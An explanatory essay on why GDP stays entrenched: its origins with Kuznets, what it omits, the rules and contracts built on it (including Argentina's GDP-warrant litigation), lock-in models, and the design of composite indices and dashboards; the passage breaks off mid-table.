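# Why an entrenched metric is hard to change: GDP, its proposed replacements and the objectives of AI systems

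## How GDP became a goal as well as a measure

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. National statistical offices calculate it under international rules called the System of National Accounts (SNA). Governments and central banks use it to tell whether an economy is growing or shrinking, and many people also treat it as a sign of whether a country is doing well. Economists developed its predecessors in the 1930s and 1940s, first to measure the severity of the Great Depression and then to plan for the Second World War. Simon Kuznets, who led the first official American estimate, warned in the same document against treating the total as a measure of welfare. Critics have repeated his warning for ninety years and proposed many other measures, but GDP remains the headline figure.

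### What the total contains

The word "final" in the definition prevents double counting. In an economy of three firms, suppose a farm sells wheat to a mill for 100, the mill sells flour to a bakery for 180, and the bakery sells bread to households for 300. These sales add up to 580, but that total counts the farm's work three times and the mill's twice. Statisticians therefore count only each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms.

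| Firm | Sales | Bought from other firms | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Mill | 180 | 100 | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Bakery | 300 | 180 | 120 | 85 | 35 |
| Total | 580 | 280 | 300 | 210 | 90 |

Value added comes to 300. Wages and profits also add up to 300, because whatever a firm has left after paying its suppliers becomes somebody's income. Households spent 300 on bread, the only product here that no firm used up in making something else. Output, income and spending therefore all give the same total. In a real economy, spending has more parts: GDP = C + I + G + X − M, where C is household consumption, I investment, G government purchases, X exports and M imports. Imports are subtracted because they were produced abroad. *To GDP and beyond*, a history of the accounts, traces this formula to a 1942 article by the economist Milton Gilbert.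 Statistical offices use different data for different parts of the accounts, so a gap between totals that should match is a sign of an error somewhere.

"Gross" means that the total includes output that replaces worn-out machines and buildings. Net domestic product (NDP) subtracts the value lost to that wear. According to *To GDP and beyond*, nobody disputes that NDP is the better concept, but it has not replaced GDP because many countries cannot estimate the wear adequately and many statisticians are uneasy about switching their principal indicator.

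### What it leaves out, and why

GDP omits most unpaid work, the depletion of natural resources, and how income is distributed. Its designers did not simply overlook these things.

Kuznets left unpaid household work out of his national total because it belonged to family life rather than business life, and because he had no reliable way to value it. In a passage reprinted in *What's the Value of US Household Production* (2017), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he called the volume of household services in 30 million American families "imposing indeed", easily large enough to change the total. He also acknowledged that leaving them out made the total a poorer guide to what the nation was producing during the Depression, when families did more for themselves as the market economy shrank.

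The production boundary was a matter of judgement, and it has changed since. Kuznets (1934), in *National Income, 1929-1932*, also left out the rent that homeowners in effect pay to themselves, which he put at about $2.7 billion for 1930, because he doubted that owning a home was participation in economic life in the way that working for a wage was. The 2008 edition of the SNA counts it. The list in CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA* also includes goods that producers keep for their own use, such as home-grown food. It includes the services of paid domestic staff too, so hiring a cook adds to GDP, while a family's own cooking does not.

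The founders gave no comparably direct explanation for leaving out depletion. The most likely reason is that national output includes, with a few exceptions, only what is bought and sold in the market economy, an organising rule described in the National Research Council's *Nature's Numbers* (1999). When a country pumps and sells oil, the sale enters the accounts, but the shrinking of the reserve does not, because it is not a transaction.

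The 1934 report covered distribution only in part. The Senate resolution behind it called for a breakdown into wages, rents, dividends and profits, and Kuznets supplied one. Between 1929 and 1932, wages in the basic industries fell by 60 per cent and salaries by 41 per cent, while property incomes across the economy fell by 30 per cent. The report did not show how much income went to rich and to poor households. Equitable Growth (2018), a Washington research group, counts the lack of such data among the limits that the creators of the accounts recognised themselves.

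### From a Senate request to a world standard

In 1932 the Senate, on a resolution from Robert La Follette, asked the Commerce Department to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. La Follette thought that more federal spending would help to end the Depression and that the government needed better data to allocate it, according to *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), a history by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which now compiles American GDP. Until then policy makers had only an impression of how far the economy had fallen. Kuznets, of the private National Bureau of Economic Research, ran the study, and the Senate received the report in January 1934. It showed that the income individuals received had fallen by 40 per cent in three years, while income produced, which also accounts for business savings and losses, had fallen by 53 per cent.

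The same report had a section on the "uses and abuses" of such figures, and there Kuznets wrote that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The passages collected in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* are more specific about how the abuse happens. A definite-looking number suggests a precision that the economy behind it does not have. People then bring their own notion of welfare or productivity and read it into the figure, whatever the estimator assumed. Kuznets gave examples: taking a 30 per cent fall in national income for a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or supposing that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off and can carry twice the debt. (Fiscal rules that cap debt as a share of GDP now rest on something close to that last inference.)

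Kuznets wanted to go further, and in 1937 he wrote of the value of estimates that left out spending that does people a disservice, starting with all spending on armaments. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle on why he lost. A government preparing for war wanted to know the economy's total capacity to produce, and it had no use for a measure in which more weapons meant less output. In Britain, John Maynard Keynes's pamphlet *How to Pay for the War* had included government spending in the total, and American estimates followed in 1941. Kuznets argued against the change in 1944 and 1945, without success, and weapons have counted towards output ever since.

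The wartime total was called gross national product, or GNP, which counts the output of a country's residents wherever they work. GDP, which counts what is made inside the country's borders, later replaced it as the headline measure. In 1941, the British economists Richard Stone and James Meade placed the totals in a system of linked accounts that used double-entry bookkeeping. The United States, Britain and Canada began negotiating a common method in 1944. A League of Nations committee under Stone adopted a report on definitions in 1947, and the first System of National Accounts (SNA) followed in 1953.

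The United Nations' System of National Accounts was revised in 1968, 1993, 2008 and 2025. The 1993 edition added full balance sheets and began to treat software as investment, and the 2008 edition did the same for research and development and, controversially, for weapons systems. Reclassifying spending as investment raises measured GDP without any increase in production. The latest edition, *System of National Accounts 2025*, keeps the theoretical framework of 2008 but updates how it treats topics such as digitalisation.

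### Description, proxy, objective

A metric like GDP can serve as a description, a proxy or an objective. As a description, GDP records how much an economy produced. As a proxy, it stands in for something harder to measure, such as how well people live. A metric becomes an objective when people use it to steer, judge or reward an institution or, in the case of AI, a machine. Kuznets supplied a description and warned about using it as a proxy.

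National output became a goal mostly after the Second World War, without anyone having to decide that it was the same thing as welfare. Under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, recipient states had to meet growth and development targets. The organisation that distributed the money used GNP as its benchmark because it needed a figure it could compare across many countries. *To GDP and beyond* recounts that experts from the programme then moved into development work at the United Nations. During the first UN Development Decade, from 1960 to 1970, the UN encouraged every developing country to aim for GNP growth of at least 5 per cent a year. China began measuring GDP only in 1992. It still sets an official growth target, and in March 2026 Fortune reported that the new target was the lowest since 1991.

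Two well-known "laws" describe what happens to a measure under this kind of pressure. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the first in 1975, and *Goodhart's law* (2018) reproduces a first-person account of its origin. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation by controlling the money supply. The money supply can be defined in several ways, and each country chose the definition that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals could explain some of that, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". People whose behaviour the target is meant to control have a reason to adjust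 to it, and the authorities have a reason to overlook this so that they can claim success. By the same account, the remark was a half-joke based on limited evidence, and other people turned it into a serious principle. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law describes the failure of a correlation, and Campbell's claim adds that the thing being measured is also damaged, as when schools teach to the test.

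These laws threaten GDP's use as a guide to welfare even when the statistical office is honest and the figure measures production correctly. A government can raise output in ways that do people little good, for instance by felling a forest faster, and calculating GDP more accurately would not prevent that. A government under pressure to hit a growth target can also falsify the figure, in which case GDP no longer measures production correctly either.

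### Satellite accounts

Statisticians have mostly responded to the omissions with satellite accounts, which are official accounts that leave GDP unchanged and are published beside the main ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, values household work by taking hours from time-use surveys, in seven categories from cooking to child care, and multiplying them by the market wage for domestic workers. According to figures from the bureau's Benjamin Bridgman, reported by Conversable Economist, this value fell relative to GDP, from 37 per cent in 1965 to 23 per cent in 2014, largely because women had moved into paid jobs.

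Those two percentages mean that a total including household work was 1.37 times GDP at the start and 1.23 times at the end, so GDP rose by about 11 per cent relative to that total over the half-century. That part of measured growth reflects the declining weight of work at home, which the headline figure cannot show. The satellite account does show it. Because the account leaves the GDP series unchanged, it does not disrupt people who rely on that series, but they can also ignore the account.

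### The case for GDP

GDP's defenders have been active lately, partly because criticism now comes from the American right as well as the environmental left. In his 2026 book *Communion*, Vice President JD Vance complains that an evening spent cooking for his children adds nothing to GDP, whereas paying a stranger to mind them while he works until midnight would add to it. He describes the production boundary correctly, and Kuznets could have made the same point. In *JD Vance's crusade against GDP is wrong and bad*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith replies that Vance's complaint gives no reason to think Americans would have closer families if they were poorer.

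GDP comes out every quarter. The SNA rests on what the United Nations (2008) calls "strict accounting conventions", so different countries' figures are roughly comparable, and the accounts contain their own cross-checks. No rival has all of these advantages. Richard Heys of Britain's Office for National Statistics, who wants further measures beside GDP, acknowledged at a London conference in May 2025 that the alternatives lack the integrated framework that makes GDP so powerful. *GDP beyond the bottom line*, Yente's summary of the panel for the British statistics regulator, reports that Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* argued that GDP's strength is its neutrality, because it measures the money value of what a country produces and people can then argue about what that is worth. Coyle, also on the panel, accepted that GDP is useful for monetary policy but doubted that it still captures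 an economy of cloud computing and unpaid digital labour.

A second defence of GDP is that it is a decent proxy for well-being. Lincicome (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, admits in *GDP Is Good, Actually* that the figure ignores leisure, housework and inequality and that authoritarian governments can game it. But across countries, higher GDP per head goes with longer lives, lower infant mortality, more schooling and greater reported happiness. If anything, he thinks, GDP understates progress, because it captures the value of inventions such as antibiotics poorly. Ten dollars' worth would today cure the infection that killed Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the 1830s. The correlations are real, but Lincicome acknowledges that some are partly built in, because the broader indices contain some of the same ingredients as GDP. The correlations also come mainly from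 comparing rich places with poor ones. They are much less useful for deciding whether a country that is already rich should accept dirtier air for another half a per cent of output, which is the sort of choice an objective metric influences.

A single figure, calculated the same way each time, also makes it harder for politicians to avoid accountability. In *Why GDP Is the GOAT of Economic Statistics*, a column that Advisor Perspectives reprinted in August 2026, the economist Allison Schrager objects that a recent UN proposal for 31 indicators would let politicians choose how the public judges them. I don't think this is a decisive argument against dashboards, but it is a real drawback.

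Others deny that GDP is to blame for much. *JD Vance's Feared “Cult of Growth” Has Never Run America* (Bourne, 2026), also from Cato, examines 17 bills since 2000 for which official scorekeepers had projected an effect on GDP. Four passed, including one projected to reduce output in the long term. Of the 13 that failed, nine were projected to raise it. The sample is small, but these bills, along with the Buy-American rules, zoning rules and environmental reviews that Bourne also lists, make it hard to argue that Congress maximises GDP. They do not rule out that GDP influences policy elsewhere, especially in a country with an official growth target.

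Prospect's *GDP is flawed, but it matters* (2018) gives the best political version of the argument. Governments watch GDP because when it falls, people lose jobs and homes and the state loses revenue. If the economy is destroying things that citizens value, they have to win the public argument for protecting them, and it is doubtful that measuring GDP differently would stop turtles from choking on plastic bags. This challenges the expectation that a new statistic will change policy by itself. The article accepts that better measures might improve government, but says their advocates have yet to show that these measures would work in practice and politically.

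## What depends on GDP, and why no country drops it first

A government could publish another measure of progress, but it could not stop calculating GDP. Treaties, budget rules and private contracts refer to GDP, and lenders and other governments would still ask for it. Replacing GDP therefore requires finding and rewriting the rules that refer to it. Many of those rules belong to groups of countries, so no country can rewrite them alone.

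### Making an inventory

Statistical offices do not know everyone who relies on their figures, because anybody can use a published number without asking. An inventory of a metric's uses therefore has to start with the texts of the laws, treaties, loan agreements and grant formulas that refer to it. For each text, the inventory should record the exact variable (total or per head, current or constant prices), what a change in that variable triggers, who can amend the rule and when the rule expires. It should also record whether the text provides for a change in statistical method, since many disputes will depend on that.

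Some of the biggest rules use gross national income (GNI) instead of GDP. GNI is GDP plus the income residents receive from abroad, minus the income the country pays to foreigners. Statisticians derive both from the same accounts, so revising those accounts usually changes both.

EU Reporter's *New global standards for macroeconomic statistics*, which reproduces a text from the EU's statistical office, mentions several uses of the figures in the European Union. They feed into the yearly review of members' economic policies, help determine what each member pays into the EU budget, and guide the allocation of funds for poorer regions. The table gives the terms of some of the best-known rules, in the EU and elsewhere.

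| Rule | Variable | Terms | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficit and debt limits | GDP | Deficit of 3 per cent, debt of 60 per cent | EU governments, unanimously |
| EU budget contributions | GNI | The largest contribution is proportional to GNI; the normal ceiling on the EU's revenue is 1.4 per cent of members' combined GNI | EU governments, unanimously, with national ratification |
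| IMF quotas | GDP | GDP has a weight of 50 per cent in the quota formula | Members with 85 per cent of the votes, for a change in quotas |
| World Bank income classes | GNI per head | In July 2025, low income was $1,135 or less and high income was above $13,935 | The World Bank |
| NATO spending pledge | GDP | 5 per cent by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core defence | Allied governments, by consensus |

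A member's quota at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) determines how much it pays in and most of its voting power, and limits how much it can normally borrow. The quota formula guides negotiations but does not decide their outcome. The World Bank's income classes have little legal force of their own, but other organisations have built rules on them. For example, the EU withdraws its standard tariff preferences from a developing country that the Bank has classed as upper-middle or high income for three years in a row.

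Even a routine revision to GDP can ease one of a country's obligations while increasing others. Suppose a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion and a deficit of €31 billion, or 3.1 per cent, just over the EU limit of 3 per cent. Its statisticians then revise GDP up by 4 per cent. The deficit falls to 2.98 per cent of GDP, so the country complies without cutting spending. But its core defence pledge rises from €35 billion to €36.4 billion, and it will probably owe more to the EU budget.

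Replacing GDP with another measure is harder, because no single conversion factor suits every country. Net domestic product (NDP), for example, subtracts the depletion of natural resources as well as depreciation under the 2025 rules. Suppose two countries each have debt at the EU limit of 60 per cent of GDP, and these deductions come to 15 per cent of GDP in the first and 20 per cent in the second. Their debts are then 70.6 and 75 per cent of NDP. If the EU changed its limit to 73 per cent of NDP, the first country could borrow more and the second would be in breach, although neither's debt had changed.

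### How a new base year cost Argentina's investors a payment

The English courts have had to settle such a dispute over a much smaller change. In December 2001 Argentina announced that it would stop paying more than $80 billion of debt, then the largest government default in history. In negotiations with creditors, its officials projected long-run growth of about 3 per cent a year. Some creditors expected 4.5 or 5 per cent and thought the country could afford to pay them more. As a compromise, the government offered securities that would pay out only if the economy did better than the official projection. It issued them in 2005 and 2010, and they run until 2035. Argentina has paid about $10 billion on them in all, according to the High Court judgment in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (Picken, 2023).

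For each year, the contract contained a "base case" figure for real GDP. Holders received a payment for a year if real GDP was above the base case and had also grown faster than the base case since the year before. They then shared 5 per cent of the excess. (The contract also capped total payments, but the cap played no part in the dispute.)

Argentina's statisticians measured real growth by valuing each year's output at the prices of one fixed base year, so that inflation would not count as growth. The choice of base year affects the growth rate. Suppose an economy produces 100 tonnes of wheat and 10 phones one year, and 100 tonnes and 15 phones the next. If a tonne of wheat costs 1 and a phone costs 10 in the base year, output rises from 200 to 250, or 25 per cent. With a later base year, when wheat still costs 1 but a phone costs only 2, the same output rises from 120 to 130, or about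 8 per cent.

Statisticians usually revise their methods and sources when they change the base year for prices. When Argentina moved from 1993 prices to 2004 prices, these other revisions alone made measured GDP about 27 per cent larger, according to the Court of Appeal judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (Popplewell, 2024). Measured growth often changed too. For 2008, it was 6.76 per cent in the old series and 3.10 per cent in the new one.

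Argentina had good reason to update the base year for its GDP figures. International guidance is to do so every five to ten years, and the country was still using 1993 prices two decades later. The IMF believed that the old method overstated GDP. In June 2011 it demanded a move to 2004 prices, in February 2013 it censured Argentina, and it later set a deadline of the end of March 2014. The statistical institute, INDEC, published its first figures in 2004 prices on 27 March 2014. The economy ministry had set money aside for a payment on growth in 2013 when it drew up its debt budget in August and September of that year, but in December 2014 it announced that it owed nothing.

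The dispute was about how to convert the base case, which the contract gave in 1993 pesos. After a change of base year, the ministry had to multiply the base case by this fraction:

real GDP in the new prices ÷ real GDP in 1993 prices

Argentina argued that it should calculate the fraction once, for 2012, and apply it to every later year. That would rescale the base case but leave its growth rate for 2013 at 3.22 per cent. Real GDP had grown by 2.93 per cent in 2004 prices, so no payment was due. The investors argued that the ministry had to calculate a new fraction for each year. In 1993 prices, GDP had grown by 4.91 per cent in 2013, so the growth factor for the base case became:

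1.0322 × 1.0293 ÷ 1.0491 ≈ 1.013

The court's figure for the threshold was 1.26 per cent, which growth of 2.93 per cent easily exceeded.

| Method | Growth in 2013 | Threshold | Payment due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 prices throughout | 4.91% | 3.22% | Yes |
| 2004 prices, one fraction for all years (Argentina) | 2.93% | 3.22% | No |
| 2004 prices, a new fraction each year (investors) | 2.93% | 1.26% | Yes |

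Under the investors' method, growth in 2004 prices appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so holders are entitled to a payment only when they would have been entitled to one under the old series. The 4.91 per cent was an estimate, because INDEC had stopped publishing the old series after the third quarter of 2013 and Argentina said it had since destroyed the data needed to complete the year. The investors' expert estimated the last quarter from INDEC's monthly index of economic activity, and the judge accepted the result.

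In April 2023 Picken ruled for the investors. He put the amount due at €643 million for the four funds and companies that had sued and about €1.33 billion for all holders, plus interest. Argentina appealed, arguing that no sensible investor would want payments to depend until 2035 on the economy of 1993, and that no statistical office had ever kept an outdated series going alongside a new one. Its expert also described a recession in which output would fall by 10 per cent in 2004 prices but rise by 3.3 per cent in 1993 prices, so the securities would still pay.

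The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2024. Popplewell accepted that the parties could sensibly have chosen Argentina's formula, and that it might have been preferable in some respects. But the contract referred to 1993 prices and made no mention of using a single fraction for 2012. The recession example needed a gap of 13.3 percentage points between the two growth rates, whereas recorded gaps since 1950 had not gone much above 3.5. Investors also had reason to avoid Argentina's formula, because it made their income depend on when the government switched to the new series. If INDEC had finished 2013 in the old prices and started the new series in 2014, holders would have been owed a payment for 2013.

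The investors had also alleged bad faith, but the courts did not rule on that, and pressure from the IMF is enough to explain the new base year. Popplewell's concern about timing also applies to an honest government. If the new method is ready in the middle of a year, a government can defend either switching at once or waiting, and the cost of the payment may influence its choice.

The ruling has an awkward consequence for reformers. Argentina has to keep producing GDP in 1993 prices for as long as the contract requires them. In 2004 the White House Council of Economic Advisers had suggested that governments issuing such securities should do exactly this. Britain has a similar case in its inflation-linked bonds, many of which still follow the Retail Price Index although the government considers the Consumer Price Index a better measure. Reformers can therefore leave old contracts on the old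 number until they expire, which means continuing to calculate it and preserving the data behind it, or they can negotiate a conversion with people who may lose money by it. (The end of LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, raised this problem for far more contracts.)

In October 2024 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal by Argentina in a case worth $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024). The Buenos Aires Times reported that Argentina had 45 days to pay or face enforcement, and that it would also lose $334 million it had already paid in Britain. Argentina did not settle the debt. Maza's *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (June 2026) reported that a deal with two other creditors had removed an obstacle to new talks, but that Argentina also faced new claims. In July the economy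 minister was still calling the case a legal problem. The analyst interviewed in Noticias y Protagonistas' *Sebastián Maril* (2026) replied that a final judgment is simply a debt, and that the government had not explained how it would finance it.

### Why nobody moves first

Argentina had only changed the base year. A country that gave up GDP altogether would face such problems with many more rules, and could no longer compare itself with other countries. It could also be penalized for not supplying the figure. The IMF treated Argentina's inaccurate price and GDP data as a breach of its membership obligations, and warned that the country could lose access to IMF loans.

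Economists first analysed this sort of problem for technical standards. In 1985 Paul David described how the QWERTY keyboard persisted because typists had learned it and employers bought the machines that typists could use. Other economists have since disputed that QWERTY was worse than its rivals. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that when technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, small early advantages can decide which one wins, and the winner may not be the best. The result is lock-in, in which each user keeps the standard because the others do, even if all of them would prefer another.

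In *Moving beyond GDP is key to tackling a world in crisis*, Allin, Coyle and Jackson (2022) compare a shared statistic such as GDP to the voltage of an electricity network. They compare replacing the headline measure with a country switching from driving on the left to driving on the right.

A small model with invented numbers shows how lock-in can hold a group of countries in place. Each country uses either GDP or a rival measure. Its benefit depends partly on the quality of the measure and partly on how many other countries use the same one:

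- benefit from GDP = 1 + 3 × the share of countries using GDP
- benefit from the rival = 2 + 3 × the share of countries using the rival

The rival is the better measure, because it is worth 2 on its own and GDP is worth only 1.

| Share using the rival | Benefit from GDP | Benefit from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| One third | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All | n/a | 5 |

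If every country switched, each would get 5 instead of 4, but a country that switches alone falls from 4 to about 2. If *x* is the share using the rival, a country does better by switching only when 2 + 3*x* is greater than 1 + 3(1 − *x*), so *x* must be more than one third. Until the share reaches that point, countries that have switched do better by going back to GDP, but once it passes one third, the remaining countries do better by switching too.

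A better rival would lower the threshold. If it were worth 3 on its own instead of 2, a sixth of countries would be enough. The threshold would also be a sixth if the rival stayed at 2 but common use mattered less, with each share multiplied by 1.5 instead of 3. Besides improving the statistic, reformers can therefore make it matter less which one other countries use, for example by persuading lenders to accept the new figures or by publishing a reliable way to convert between the two.

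The model treats all countries as equal, although a breakaway by the United States, China and the EU would matter more than one by the same number of small states. It also leaves out communication. In 1985 Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that when users decide in turn, they all switch if each knows that the others prefer the new standard, but they can get stuck with the old one if they are unsure of one another's preferences. Public commitments could remove some of that uncertainty, but only if every government does prefer the new measure. A government whose growth depends on using up forests or oil may prefer GDP because a broader measure would make its record look worse, and better coordination would not change that preference.

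The comparison with driving is also limited, because a country can publish GDP alongside a rival measure, as many already do. Lock-in matters when a rule has room for only one number, especially if several countries share the rule, as with the EU debt limit. A finance ministry deciding how to spend its own budget can consider other indicators without anyone else's agreement, and Allin and colleagues point out that New Zealand's Treasury does so. An inventory of GDP's uses should therefore separate those a government controls from those it shares with other countries, since it can change its own without waiting for a third of the world.

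### Too many alternatives

So far the model has included only one rival to GDP. Suppose 40 per cent of countries leave GDP but divide equally among four new measures. Each measure has only 10 per cent of countries, so its users get 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. The countries that stayed with GDP get 2.8, so those that left would do better to return. If they had all chosen the same rival, they would have got 3.2. With four equal rivals, more than 53 per cent of countries have to leave GDP before they do better than the countries that stay. This threshold approaches two thirds as the number of rivals grows.

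There are far more than four alternatives. *Fragmentation and complexity as obstacles to the beyond GDP transition* (Ríos-Ocampo, Cunico and Gary, 2025), published in the January 2026 volume of *Ecological Economics*, examines why so many measures have had so little influence. UNSW Business School's article on the study, *A flawed metric*, reports that the researchers, two of whom are at UNSW, counted 232 alternatives by 2020. A third of these, 77, appeared between the 2009 report of a French commission led by Joseph Stiglitz and the adoption of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in 2015. Each measure contains between 4 and 472 indicators.

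The researchers reviewed the literature on alternatives to GDP, added data on trends since 1970 and combined the two in a causal map. This is a diagram in which arrows join one factor to another, and each arrow stands for a claim that a change in one raises or lowers the other. If a chain of arrows leads back to where it started and strengthens the original change, it forms a reinforcing loop. The study describes three such loops:

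- **Conforming with the GDP standard.** As more countries use GDP, other countries have more need of it for trade, investment and diplomacy, so they use it too.
- **Beyond GDP fragmentation.** Dissatisfaction with GDP leads people to propose new measures. The growing choice makes agreement harder, GDP stays in place, and the continuing dissatisfaction produces more proposals.
- **Differentiation by more indicators.** Designers add indicators to make a new measure stand out from the existing ones. The next designer has to add still more, and the measures become harder to understand. The average number of indicators has risen steadily since 1990.

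The researchers conclude that continued calls for broader measures "may have the paradoxical effect of strengthening GDP use". UNSW Business School goes further, stating that efforts to replace GDP did strengthen its dominance. The method can support only the more cautious claim. A causal map can combine scattered claims into one explanation, show whether they fit together and reveal feedback that a list of obstacles would hide. It cannot by itself establish that the arrows are right, measure their strength or show what would have happened if reformers had proposed fewer measures. The theory would predict the 232 alternatives and GDP's continued dominance, but one would also expect both if governments preferred GDP and ignored everything else.

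Some of the history fits the fragmentation argument poorly. GDP was already the standard in 1970, before most of the alternatives existed, so fragmentation cannot explain how it became dominant. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health in a single number, has been prominent since 1990 without displacing GDP, so being simple and well known is evidently not enough. The first loop, in which countries use GDP because others do, may explain most of GDP's persistence, with fragmentation making it somewhat harder to replace.

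GDP is easily blamed for decisions based on other calculations. Planners of a new city centre in Western Sydney dropped a large public pool because its business case did not show a big enough economic contribution. Gary, one of the researchers, suggests that broader measures of progress might have saved it. Perhaps so, but a business case is calculated separately from national GDP, under its own rules about which benefits count, and replacing GDP as the headline figure would not change those rules. An inventory should list them as a separate target for reform.

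The poor adoption of alternatives to GDP is less disputed. In *Beyond GDP*, a separate review, Jansen, Wang and colleagues also find that good proposals have had limited influence on policy and public debate. Allin and colleagues made a similar point about fragmentation in 2022, arguing that the alternatives were too varied to build a consensus and that few of them helped users weigh one indicator against another.

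Ríos-Ocampo and colleagues recommend that reformers stop adding measures and unite behind one or a handful. That advice is sensible even if fragmentation explains only part of why GDP persists, because agreeing on a measure takes little effort compared with designing another index, and a shared alternative needs fewer countries to adopt it before it becomes attractive to others. Bizikova and Adhikari, two researchers on sustainable development, think that the UN expert group behind the 2026 dashboard has moved the debate from whether alternatives are needed to how countries can put them into practice. To replace GDP in rules such as the EU debt limit, countries will still need a single figure to use as the denominator.

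## One number or many: designing a replacement

A replacement for GDP could be a composite index, which combines several indicators into one number using chosen weights, or a dashboard, which shows them side by side. A single number suits a rule such as the EU debt limit, but a health minister learns little from a score that mixes life expectancy with homicides. A dashboard often cannot show whether a country is better off overall, and an index can do so only by using weights that reasonable people dispute.

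Both difficulties were familiar by 2009, when the French commission that Stiglitz led with the economists Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi published its report. Its best-known advice was to shift the emphasis of statistics from production to people's well-being. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, reprints less famous passages. The commission complained that most dashboards did not rank their indicators or explain how one affected another, and that they lacked "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure". It found that designers of indices usually published their weights but seldom justified the value judgements behind them. It asked statistical offices to provide the data from which people could build several different indices. But it did not want present well-being and sustainability merged into one number, and compared such a measure to a single gauge that combined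 a car's speed with the fuel left in its tank.

### When the indicators disagree

If every indicator on a dashboard improves, the country is better off whatever weight each one gets, but this seldom happens with a long list. If a dashboard has 31 indicators and each has a 90 per cent chance of improving in a given year, independently of the others, all 31 will improve in only about 4 per cent of years. Real indicators are not independent, and many improve together as a country gets richer, but greenhouse gas emissions often worsen.

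Marc Fleurbaey, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, argues that people who use a dashboard to make decisions end up constructing an index anyway. A government that spends its last million on clean air instead of schools has decided which matters more at that point. If all its decisions are consistent with one another, some set of weights would reproduce them, and it would be better to state those weights openly. The argument depends on that consistency, which budgets may lack because they come out of bargaining between ministries and parties.

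Fleurbaey also thinks an index is of little use without a dashboard, because when the index falls, people want to know which component pulled it down. He wants the index designed first and the dashboard derived from it. The European Commission has piloted a system that combines the two, which Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe as two layers of indicators with a matching set of summary indices.

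### How the Human Development Index averages

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index. The UN Development Programme, which publishes it, first converts life expectancy, schooling and income per head to scores between 0 and 1. A life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 scores 1, so 72 years scores 0.8. The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 and is logarithmic, so an extra dollar counts for less in a richer country.

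Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, their sum divided by three. Since then it has been the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, and this change can reverse a ranking.

| | Uneven country | Even country |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.57 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean | 0.545 | 0.57 |

Under an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in one score makes up for a loss of 0.1 in any other. A geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so raising one score from 0.3 to 0.4, a gain of a third, more than makes up for a fall in another from 0.9 to 0.8, a loss of a ninth. The programme switched to the geometric mean so that success in one area would no longer fully compensate for failure in another. Changing the weights can have the same effect. The uneven country loses even under the arithmetic mean if its weakest score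 counts for just over 40 per cent instead of a third and the other two share the rest equally.

The 2010 formula had an awkward side effect, to which the economist Martin Ravallion soon drew attention. Any index that includes both income and life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them. Under the geometric formula, with income per head *y* and life expectancy *L*, one more year of life raises the index by as much as this amount of extra annual income per head:

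*y* × ln(*y* ÷ 100) ÷ (*L* − 20)

Under the geometric mean used in the Human Development Index, an extra year of life expectancy raises a country's score as much as about $58 of extra income per person if the country has an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60. In a country with $50,000 and 80 years, the equivalent is about $5,200. With an arithmetic mean on the same scales, the figures would be about $102 and $5,100. The poor country scores lower on income than on life expectancy, and a geometric mean gives more weight to improvements in the lowest score, so extra income counts for more there. The switch to a geometric mean was meant to stop money from compensating for short lives, but in some of the poorest countries it has made a year of life count for less relative to money.

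The index also uses national averages, so it cannot show whether the same people have several problems at once. For example, two villages of four people might each have two poor residents and two sick ones. Their averages would be identical even if the same two people were both poor and sick in the first village, while everyone in the second had just one of the problems. To tell the villages apart, a statistician has to measure each person's well-being first and then combine the results.

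That is the approach Fleurbaey prefers. For *n* people with levels of well-being *u*, one standard formula is:

W = [(*u*₁^(1−ρ) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−ρ)) ÷ *n*]^(1÷(1−ρ))

W is the level at which an equal distribution would be just as good as the actual unequal one. The number ρ sets how much inequality matters. For two people at 10 and 40, W is 25 (the plain average) when ρ is 0, approaches 20 (the geometric mean) as ρ approaches 1, and is 16 when ρ is 2. The data cannot determine ρ, because choosing it means judging how much priority the worse-off deserve.

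### Where the weights come from

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, distinguishes data-driven weights from normative weights, which rest on an explicit judgement. Normative weights may be equal, come from experts or the public, or reflect people's preferences.

| Source of the weights | Method | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
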